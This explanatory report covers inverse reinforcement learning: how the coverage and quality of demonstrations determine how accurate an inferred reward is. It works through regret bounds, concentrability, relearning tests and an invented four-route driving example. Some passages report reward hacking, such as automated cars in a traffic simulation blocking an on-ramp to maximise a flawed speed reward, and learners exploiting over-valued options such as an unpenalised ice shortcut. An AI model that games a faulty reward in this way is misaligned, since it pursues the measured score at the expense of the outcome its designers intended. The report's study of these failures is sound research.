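# How the coverage and quality of demonstrations affect the accuracy of a learned reward

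## What is learned from demonstrations, and what do coverage and quality mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number that expresses how desirable the action is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In IRL, a demonstrator who can already do the task supplies recorded behaviour, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain it. Another agent, the learner, can then train on the inferred reward.

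Engineers use IRL for tasks that people find easier to perform than to describe. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A hand-written reward might add a point when the car's speed gets closer to that of the traffic and subtract a point when the difference grows. This leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add more terms and tune their relative weights. Recordings of drivers on entry ramps already contain those trade-offs. In an early application of IRL, researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 measured quantities and used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

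The accuracy of the inferred reward depends on the recordings, particularly on how much of the task they cover (coverage) and how well the demonstrators perform it (quality). Defining these terms requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### States, actions, return and features

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. A state is a situation, such as a car's lane, speed and distance to the next vehicle. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as brake, hold speed or accelerate. The next state depends on the current state and action, and often partly on chance. For example, braking on a wet road usually slows the car but sometimes makes it slide. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Part of a driving policy might be to brake whenever the car ahead is within twenty metres.

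The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three successive steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. Braking may slightly reduce the immediate reward but still have the higher value, because it prevents a collision two steps later.

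A policy's occupancy measure describes how much time the policy spends in each state-action pair. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by adding up the discounted probabilities of visiting that pair at each time step. Suppose a car spends its first step in a car park and every later step on the motorway. With γ = 0.9, the car park's total is 1 and the motorway's is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Multiplying both by 1 − γ turns them into shares of discounted time, 10 per cent and 90 per cent, and "occupancy measure" below means these shares. The return is the sum of each pair's unscaled total multiplied by its reward. If the reward is 0 per step in the car park and 1 per step on the motorway, the return is 9. The policy determines the totals and the reward function determines the value of each visit, so the two can be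 calculated separately.

Listing a separate reward for every state is hopeless in most tasks, so many methods build the reward from features. A feature is a measured property of a situation or action on which the reward depends, such as speed, or whether the wheels are on grass. The usual form is a weighted sum,

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. IRL then has only k numbers to find. A weight estimated in one place also applies everywhere else the same feature occurs, which is how a learned reward can extend to states that no demonstrator visited. The extension is only as good as the list of features. Arora and Doshi stress that the features must include everything the demonstrator cares about and must also keep those concerns apart.

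### The inference problem and its assumptions

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines the problem as a pair consisting of an environment without its reward function and a demonstrator's policy. A solution is a reward function under which that policy is optimal. In practice, the algorithm usually receives a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, rather than the policy. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so an algorithm that returns only one needs a further rule for choosing it.

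Subtracting a learned reward from the true one can give a misleading measure of its accuracy. Multiplying every reward by ten creates a large numerical difference but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Conversely, Arora and Doshi point out that two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour if they disagree at a few state-action pairs. Counting the states in which two policies choose differently can also mislead, since a single wrong choice may ruin the task. Arora and Doshi therefore prefer to compare the values of the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Regret, the true return of the best policy minus that of the learned policy, is a similar measure that also works when the demonstrators are mediocre. Researchers can compute it only where the true reward is known, which in practice means in experiments.

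Any IRL algorithm also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward. The simplest is exact optimality, which means that the demonstrator takes only the highest-value actions. Under this assumption, if a driver misses a turning, the algorithm must look for a reward function that makes missing it the best thing to do.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses actions with probability

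$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available in state s. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula as the standard model of a demonstrator and multiply the probabilities over all recorded choices, which gives the likelihood of the whole dataset under a candidate reward. The coefficient β sets the level of skill. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the optimal actions, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains. Take two actions whose values differ by 1. The demonstrator picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 95 per cent at β = 3. Costly mistakes are also rarer than cheap ones: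 at β = 1, widening the difference in value from 1 to 3 cuts the share of wrong choices from 27 per cent to 5.

The formula is simpler when a choice has no later consequences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives this one-step form, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward.

Neither assumption describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models, and find that some kinds of mismatch lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

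Maximum-entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time, works on average features. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights and computes the policy they imply, one that earns a high return while keeping its choices as random as it can. It compares that policy's average discounted feature totals, μ(π), with the demonstrators' totals, μ(D), and moves the weights by a small step α in the direction of the difference:

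$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\mu(D) - \mu(\pi)\big)$$

The algorithm raises the weight on speed if the demonstrators drive faster than the current policy, and lowers the weight on grass if they touch the grass less. It repeats both steps until the policy's feature totals match the demonstrators'. The implied policy then earns the same return as the demonstrators under any reward that is linear in those features, including the true one, even if the learned weights are wrong. The preference for randomness breaks ties between candidate rewards and lets the model treat an odd action as a mistake. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, derives the same weights as those that make the recorded trajectories most probable when a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. In a one-step choice, the maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational policies are the same because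 there is no future reward to value differently.

### Coverage and quality

Coverage is how much of the state-action or feature space the data include, relative to the parts the learner will visit. Quality is how close the demonstrators' true return is to the highest attainable return. Near-optimal demonstrations come close to this maximum, while a mixed-quality set ranges from poor to near-optimal.

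Demonstrations can easily have high quality without broad coverage, or broad coverage without high quality. A dataset made of 100 copies of a perfect 50-step drive has 5,000 steps of the highest quality but at most 50 distinct state-action pairs. A driver who picks every action at random for 5,000 steps may well visit many times as many distinct pairs but get a very low return.

The most careful measurements of this separation come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on logged data without further trials. The logs include the reward at every step, which IRL has to infer, so findings about training do not carry over directly to IRL, but the ways of describing a dataset do. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures coverage as the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same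 size. It measures quality as the average return, rescaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best available policy scores 1. Across 150 datasets from six simulated environments, expert data had the highest quality on average but low coverage, while random data had low quality and higher coverage. Data gathered over the whole course of an agent's training scored fairly well on both measures.

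van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, applied the same two measures to factory scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines and tries to finish as early as possible. They generated schedules with simple dispatching rules, with a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly recombines good schedules) and at random.

| Source of the schedules | Schedules per problem | Coverage (dispatching rules = 1) | Quality | Distance from near-optimal schedules |
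|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.033 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 0.030 |
| Rules and genetic algorithm together | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 0.029 |
| Random choice | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 0.031 |

Dispatching rules and random choice produced schedules with the same average return, 0.58, but the random schedules cover nearly eight times as many state-action pairs. This is partly because there are six times as many random schedules. Volume cannot be the main reason, though, because the genetic algorithm supplied twice as many schedules as random choice and covered less than half as much. The same average return can also come from uniformly mediocre schedules or from a wide mix of good and bad ones. The best schedules from the dispatching rules overran the best known finishing time by about 14 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for the best random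 schedules, so the rules must also have produced some very poor schedules.

The last column measures coverage "judged against where the learner will go". Van Remmerden and colleagues took a near-optimal schedule for each problem and measured how far its steps lay from the ten most similar steps in the dataset. On this measure, the large lead of random choice disappears, and the four values are so close relative to their spread that their order means little. A raw count of distinct pairs gives a pair that no sensible policy would reach the same weight as one that the learner will encounter constantly.

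*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) also notes that random behaviour tries many actions, but only in the states it can reach. Someone who steers at random will explore a car park thoroughly but rarely reach the motorway. Sophisticated algorithms still depend on coverage. Bajgar and colleagues estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of one, yet they still recommend adding data from outside the demonstrators' paths, because their estimate is trained only where data exist.

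### Skill and aims

Demonstrators may behave differently because some are better at the task or because they want different things. A beginner and a professional driver who both want to arrive quickly and safely have the same reward function, but the beginner makes more errors in pursuing it. A tourist who takes the coast road for the view has a different reward function and may be following it perfectly.

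The Boltzmann formula can represent differences in skill by giving all demonstrators the same reward but each a personal β, which is high for a precise person and low for a nearly random one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this approach for people who compare options. Behaviour alone does not reveal β, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Estimating β therefore requires a task whose reward is already known, as the survey notes. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. The formula suggests why, since a larger assumed β makes an ordinary slip look more like a deliberate choice.

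Other work describes demonstrators' skill without the Boltzmann formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal demonstrator with several weaker ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require any demonstrator to be optimal, and represents each demonstrator by an occupancy measure and a stated level of suboptimality.

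Modelling different aims takes more than one reward function. Arora and Doshi describe a method that cuts a trajectory into segments and fits a separate reward to each, assuming that each segment serves its own subgoal. But the recordings are not labelled with the drivers' aims, so it may be unclear whether a driver who keeps crossing the grass has misjudged it or likes it. An algorithm that assumes a shared reward would let the tourist's taste for scenery affect the weights it learns for everyone. From here on, this report assumes that the demonstrators share one true reward and differ only in skill.

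### A driver with four routes

The later arguments use an invented example in which a driver chooses one of four options. The true reward depends on three features: the progress made, whether the route crosses grass and whether it crosses ice. Their true weights are (1, −2, −5), so progress is good, driving over grass is bad and driving over ice is much worse.

| Option | Progress | Grass | Ice | True return |
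|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass shortcut | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |
| Ice shortcut | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trip is a single choice, so no discounting is needed. An option's return is its reward, and the occupancy measure is the share of trips on which the driver takes each option. A demonstration records one such choice. The IRL algorithm must infer the weights from these records and the three features of every option.

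## Why must the learned reward be accurate where good policies rarely go?

A learner trained on a faulty reward may spend most of its time in states that the demonstrators rarely visited. Its true return then depends on how accurate the learned reward is in those states, no matter how well that reward fits the demonstrations.

### The regret bound

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Let π\* be the best policy under R, and π̂ the learner's policy, which maximises R̂. A policy's expected return is its average reward under its occupancy measure d, divided by 1 − γ:

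$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[R]$$

The division converts shares of time back into discounted totals. In the earlier motorway example, it gives 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Regret is J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂). Adding and subtracting both policies' returns under the learned reward splits it into three differences:

$$\big[J_R(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)\big]$$

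The middle difference cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher return under R̂ than π̂ does. Dropping it can only increase the total, which leaves

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d_{\pi^*}}[R - \hat R] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\hat\pi}}[\hat R - R]\Big).$$

The optimal-policy term, the average of R − R̂, measures how much the learned reward undervalues what the best policy does. The learner term, the average of R̂ − R, measures how much the learned reward overvalues what the learner does.

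Near-optimal demonstrators usually spend their time in much the same state-action pairs as π\*, so their data can keep only the optimal-policy term small. Even that may fail if several routes are equally good and the demonstrators all take the same one. The learner term is harder to control because π̂ does not exist until someone has learned R̂ and trained a policy on it. A held-out test set does not solve this problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can only establish accuracy on the distribution it came from, and optimising the reward necessarily changes the distribution.

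The example of the driver with four routes illustrates both terms. Suppose the learned weights are (1, −2, 0), which are correct except that ice carries no penalty. The learned rewards are then 1 for the road, −0.5 for the grass shortcut, 2 for the ice shortcut and 0 for staying put. The learner takes the ice shortcut, whose true return is −3. The road's true return is 1, so the regret is 4. The optimal-policy term is 0 because the learned reward for the road is correct, which also means that a dataset of perfect driving would not reveal the error. The learner term is 2 − (−3) = 5. Because this is a single choice with no discounting, the bound is the sum of the two terms, 5. It exceeds the regret by 1 because it leaves out the middle difference, 1 − 2 = −1.

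The direction of the error also matters, because undervaluing bad options does no harm as long as the good ones keep their value. If the learned weight on ice were −50 instead of −5, the learned reward for the ice shortcut would be wrong by 45, but the learner would still take the road and its regret would be 0.

The factor 1/(1−γ) is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so in long tasks a small average error can greatly reduce the return. The bound also assumes that the learner finds the best policy under R̂. If it doesn't, the middle difference may be positive and has to stay in the sum.

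### Differences that change no policy

Some differences between R and R̂ should not count as errors. One, mentioned in the previous section, is multiplying every reward by a positive constant. Another is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state.

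For instance, if Φ is 5 on the motorway and 0 in the car park, with γ = 0.9, then entering the motorway adds 4.5 to the reward and each further step there subtracts 0.5. The discounted sum of those later penalties is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which cancels the bonus.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average reward unchanged. Skalse and colleagues note that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two nearly identical rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, so comparing raw reward values can miss a complete reversal.

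The regret bound can account for these differences because a policy that maximises R̂ also maximises every rescaled or shaped version of R̂. The bound therefore holds for each version, and the version with the smallest total error is the one to use.

### The concentrability coefficient

Researchers can often estimate how well a reward fits the data, but the learner term depends on the learner's occupancy measure. The concentrability coefficient connects the two. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between the learner's visiting frequency and the data's:

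$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}$$

Each pair has at most C times as much weight in the learner's distribution as in the data. The learner's average absolute error is therefore at most C times the average absolute error on the data.

Suppose a region holds 2 per cent of the data, and the learned reward is wrong by 0.5 there and correct everywhere else. The average error on the data is only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. For a learner that spends 60 per cent of its time in the region, the average error is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the learner's visits within the region are distributed in the same proportions as the data, C is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. At γ = 0.99, an average overestimate of 0.30 can add 30 to the regret, compared with 1 for a learner that spends 2 per cent of its time in the region.

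If the data contain no example of something the learner does, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which analyses learned rewards for one-step choices, explicitly adopts this convention. It defines one coverage coefficient for a single policy and another for a class of policies, and the class coefficient is at least as large as the coefficient of any policy in the class. Before training, nobody knows which policy will score highest under the learned reward, so a guarantee for a learner that simply maximises that reward has to allow for the worst-covered policy in the class.

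When the reward depends on features, the data need to cover those features rather than every state-action pair. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a pool of logged behaviour for which an engineer can buy reward labels. If the best policy depends on a combination of features that the pool doesn't cover, no strategy for choosing labels can recover that policy's reward. For example, if good driving requires crossing a bridge and no recording includes one, labelling every recorded step gives no information about the reward for crossing it. The same reasoning applies to a feature that only the learner will encounter.

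Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proved a bound of the same kind for a distance called EPIC. To compute it, they put each reward function into a standard form that removes shaping, then measure how strongly the two standard forms correlate over a chosen distribution of transitions, or steps from one state to the next. The distance runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1. The regret is then at most

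$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K plays the part of the concentrability coefficient: at any time step, no transition may be more than K times as frequent under either the truly best policy or the best policy for the learned reward as it is in the chosen distribution. Checking every transition equally often keeps K finite but can make it enormous. With 400 states and four actions, the guaranteed limit on K is 640,000. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions only.

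Skalse and colleagues object that this bound applies only to exactly optimal policies. Their STARC distances bound the worst-case regret for any pair of policies, but computing them requires knowing how actions change the state, which computing EPIC does not.

To show how narrow coverage can hide a reward's errors, Gleave and colleagues built a faulty reward called Mirage for a simulated maze where a point must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, then trained new learners on it. The table compares Mirage with the true reward and three learned rewards. Returns closer to zero are better.

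| Reward | EPIC distance × 1,000, random policy | Expert | Mixture | True return of a new learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

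Measured on the expert's transitions, Mirage scores as close to the true reward as the true reward itself does, yet learners trained on it do about as badly as any in the table. On random transitions, it also scores closer than the reward learned from preference comparisons, even though that reward trained good learners. Only the mixture of the two kinds of transitions reveals the fault, because the expert gets around the wall and the random policy then strays from the goal. Mirage was designed to defeat such measurements, but it has the same structure as the 2 per cent example.

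### When learners enter poorly covered regions

A learner reaches such regions on three occasions: early in training, late in training and after a change of conditions.

Early in training, a learner behaves almost at random. If it is driving a car, it leaves the road within seconds and ends up in positions that no competent driver would have recorded. The reward must then rank bad situations above worse ones so that the learner can work its way back. If it doesn't, training may stall, and the middle difference in the regret calculation becomes positive.

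The two rewards learned from demonstrations in the table illustrate this. Gleave and colleagues obtained them with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward model to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's while training the policy to earn a high reward. The policies trained alongside the two rewards earned true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the original policies' transitions but not on those of a policy starting from scratch.

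Late in training, the learner is good at maximising the learned reward and moves towards whatever scores highest. Optimisation tends to select options whose learned reward is too high, as with the ice shortcut, so training well may itself lead the learner away from the demonstrators' states. Its score under the learned reward then keeps rising while its true return falls.

When conditions change, even a previously successful learner can end up in states it used to avoid. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The learner goes to A, as the user wants, so nothing appears to be wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the learner goes to C, the worst of the three.

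A change in how actions work can have the same effect. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal route, so demonstrations would fit either one. When the agent may slip, the best policy for the reward with the cliff takes a detour that lowers its total reward by 1 to avoid the risk of falling.

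### Training a second learner from scratch

Many methods train a policy while still learning the reward, and researchers report how well that policy does. This can conceal a poor reward, as the maze results show. A relearning test freezes the learned reward, trains a new learner on it from a random start and scores that learner by the true reward.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) centred an early study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, on this test. They credit the idea to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), who gave half a page to such a check in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a study using nine video games.

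McKinney and colleagues learned rewards from preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. A policy called the sampler acted in the environment, and a labeller compared pairs of short segments of its behaviour. The algorithm fitted a reward to the comparisons, trained the sampler further on that reward, and repeated these steps. The labeller was a program that knew the true reward and made Boltzmann-rational choices based on each segment's total reward, so faults in the learned reward could not come from a mistaken model of the labeller.

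Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more steps, the sampler trained longer between batches of segments. For each step total they learned ten rewards, and for each reward they trained five new learners, which they call relearners.

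As the budget increased, the sampler's true return rose while the relearners' fell. Anyone who looked only at the sampler would have concluded that larger budgets produced better rewards.

McKinney and colleagues then examined which segments the labeller had compared. In a run with 8 million steps, the segments clustered at high true returns, because the sampler was already good when it supplied most of them. In a run with 1 million steps, they were spread across the whole range. They hypothesise that the reward model in the longer run overfitted to good behaviour and had too few examples of the transition from bad to good, so it gave poor guidance to a learner starting from scratch. This agrees with the account of early training above, but the experiment does not establish it, because changing the number of steps affects all of reward learning and they did not vary the spread of returns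 on its own.

In a separate experiment, McKinney and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap divides an inside room from an outside one. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed there, so they covered the outside room poorly. When a single neural network represented the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five.

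The comparisons hardly constrain the networks in the outside room, so a single network sometimes assigns a very high reward to a cell there, and a relearner that maximises the reward goes to that cell. Different networks tend to make this mistake in different cells. If one of five networks gives a cell 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, which is lower than the true reward of 10 inside. Averaging does not recover the true rewards in the outside room, and it would not help if all five networks made the same mistake.

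The relearner also trains differently in the grid experiments than in HalfCheetah. On the grids, McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward without trial and error. Because the relearner never goes through an incompetent stage, the failures in the two-room grid must come from maximising a wrong reward rather than from poor guidance early in training.

That may also help explain why more sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners in the tabular setting, a 10 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner, which is small enough to treat each cell separately. The learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward did, however, begin to increase after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a sampler on such a small grid either finds the optimal policy or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. They also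 caution that their true rewards and environments were simple, and that failures in harder tasks may have other causes.

The HalfCheetah result applies to near-optimal demonstrations only by analogy. Segments from a well-trained sampler have returns similar to those of expert demonstrations, but the labeller also judged which of two segments was better, and demonstrations do not include that information.

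### Later tests

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran the relearning test on rewards inferred from demonstrations. For each of several simulated walking and hopping tasks, they gave an adversarial IRL method 100 expert trajectories, then trained new learners on the final reward in the same environment. The new learners ended with a negative true return in the four-legged robot task. In the other tasks, they improved for a while, then levelled off below the expert.

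Their explanation concerns how the reward and the policy train together. Older IRL methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Newer ones save computation by improving the policy only slightly between adjustments. The reward model is therefore trained mostly on the current policy's behaviour, and may lose accuracy in the states that earlier, worse policies visited, which a new learner also has to pass through.

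Sapora and colleagues made three main changes. They kept the trajectories of all past policies for training the reward, averaged the rewards of five models trained against different policies, and occasionally restarted the policy from a random initialisation. New learners then did significantly better, although they needed long training in some tasks. The demonstrations stayed the same, but the range of other behaviour the algorithm compared them with changed. The coverage of both the demonstrations and the learner's own trajectories therefore matters in IRL.

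Shaping does not change the ranking of policies, but the same experiments show that it can greatly change how long a learner takes to find a good one. When Sapora and colleagues shaped the reward with the expert's value function, an estimate of future return from each state, training slowed in three of four tasks. They suspect that the estimate is accurate only in states the expert visits, and that a beginner starts elsewhere. A shaping term that they optimised for fast training worked better, and it also helped when they retrained learners on robots whose limbs differed in length from those in the demonstrations.

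Other relearning tests have gone better. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023), learners trained from scratch in a maze on a reward taken from generative models of behaviour earned 73.72 per cent as much as learners trained on the true reward, while a random policy earned almost nothing. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports that its recovered rewards gave the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings of a maze task and a simulated kitchen. For two harder manipulation tasks, the study checked only whether the reward separated good trajectories from bad ones. This is a weaker test because it scores existing trajectories rather than those a learner would seek out.

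*IR³* (2026) trained language models on a reward inferred from another model's outputs. Their average true reward was 4.41, compared with 2.15 for the baseline model. But the baseline's output distribution was already close to the imitated model's, so this was an easier test than learning to walk from random movements.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, cite McKinney and colleagues' findings as the reason for their retraining check. Their method starts from a flawed, human-written reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that others could not merge. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects simulated preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, learns a correction to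 the reward, and repeats. Each round therefore gathers evidence in the states the current learner visits, which determine the learner term.

To check the repaired rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to train new policies from different random starts. The policies were near-optimal in all three tasks (traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing). The results are averages over only three random seeds. When the researchers trained for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance improved in the pandemic task and did not suffer in traffic control, but it eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing. A reward can therefore guide a new policy to good performance and still fail under further optimisation. They advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

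## What do near-optimal demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward?

If a demonstrator always chooses the best action, the demonstrations show which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Many reward functions therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly but differ in how much worse they rate each action the demonstrator avoided. These differences matter only when the learner can't do what the demonstrator did, or when its training stops slightly short of the best policy.

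### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Metelli and colleagues treat the whole set as the solution to an IRL problem and postpone the choice of a single reward. The set is never empty. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that it always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

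A short derivation gives the form of all the other members. Take any reward R in the set, and let V(s) be the highest expected return attainable from state s under R. If the demonstrator takes action a in s, then a is optimal, so its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals V(s). If the demonstrator never takes a, the action may fall short of V(s) by some amount ζ(s, a), which is zero or positive. One formula covers both cases:

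$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the demonstrator never takes } a \text{ in } s\}$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Conversely, any function V and any non-negative ζ produce a feasible reward. Zhao and colleagues credit this result to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and Metelli and colleagues state it for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

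The first two terms amount to potential shaping with Φ = −V, so they don't affect how the reward ranks policies. Apart from scale, every difference that matters between two feasible rewards lies in ζ. Optimality fixes the sign of ζ but not its size. Counting how often the demonstrator takes each action doesn't help either. Metelli and colleagues note that any action an optimal demonstrator takes is optimal, regardless of how often they take it. A driver who splits trips 70 to 30 between two roads therefore provides the same information as one who splits them evenly.

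This formula requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, even those it never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) drops that requirement, since a policy's return depends only on the states it can reach. The only remaining limit on rewards in unvisited states is that no detour through those states may earn more than the demonstrator's own route. There is no lower limit, so a detour slightly worse than that route is as consistent with the demonstrations as a disastrous one.

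Even estimating the feasible set takes broad coverage. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrator choices an algorithm must sample grows in proportion to the number of states, even if the reward and the dynamics are linear in known features. The proof uses a task with two actions and one feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, any non-negative weight is feasible. If it takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good, so the weight must be zero. An algorithm that has not sampled that state cannot distinguish the two cases.

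### The closed road

In the example of the driver with four routes, suppose that every recorded trip takes the road. Under weights (w₁, w₂, w₃), the road returns w₁, the grass shortcut 1.5w₁ + w₂, the ice shortcut 2w₁ + w₃ and staying put 0. The road is optimal exactly when

$$w_1 \ge 0, \qquad w_2 \le -0.5\,w_1, \qquad w_3 \le -w_1.$$

Ten thousand more trips along the road would add no constraints beyond these three inequalities. Both the true weights (1, −2, −5) and the weights (1, −4, −1.2) satisfy them.

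| Option | True return | True ζ | Return under (1, −4, −1.2) | ζ under (1, −4, −1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass shortcut | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Ice shortcut | −3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staying put | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the road is open, a learner trained on either set of weights takes it and has no regret. If the road closes, the best remaining option is to stay put, for a true return of 0. The alternative weights give the ice shortcut 0.8 and staying put 0, so a learner trained on them takes the ice and loses 3 in true return.

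The demonstrations are consistent with every ranking of the three remaining options. With w₁ = 1, each of the two shortcuts can have any learned return up to 1, while staying put has a return of 0.

Imperfect training can cause regret even when the road is open. Under the alternative weights, taking the ice returns only 0.2 less than taking the road. A learner that stops training 0.2 short of the best return under those weights might be taking the ice on every trip, with a regret of 4.

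If the demonstrators are only near-optimal, even more rewards fit. Lazzati and colleagues measure the gap between the best return under a reward and the return of the demonstrator's policy, and they accept any reward for which this gap is within a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the weights (1, −4, −0.9) are also accepted. These weights give the ice shortcut a return of 1.1 and the road a return of 1, so the learner takes the ice even when the road is open.

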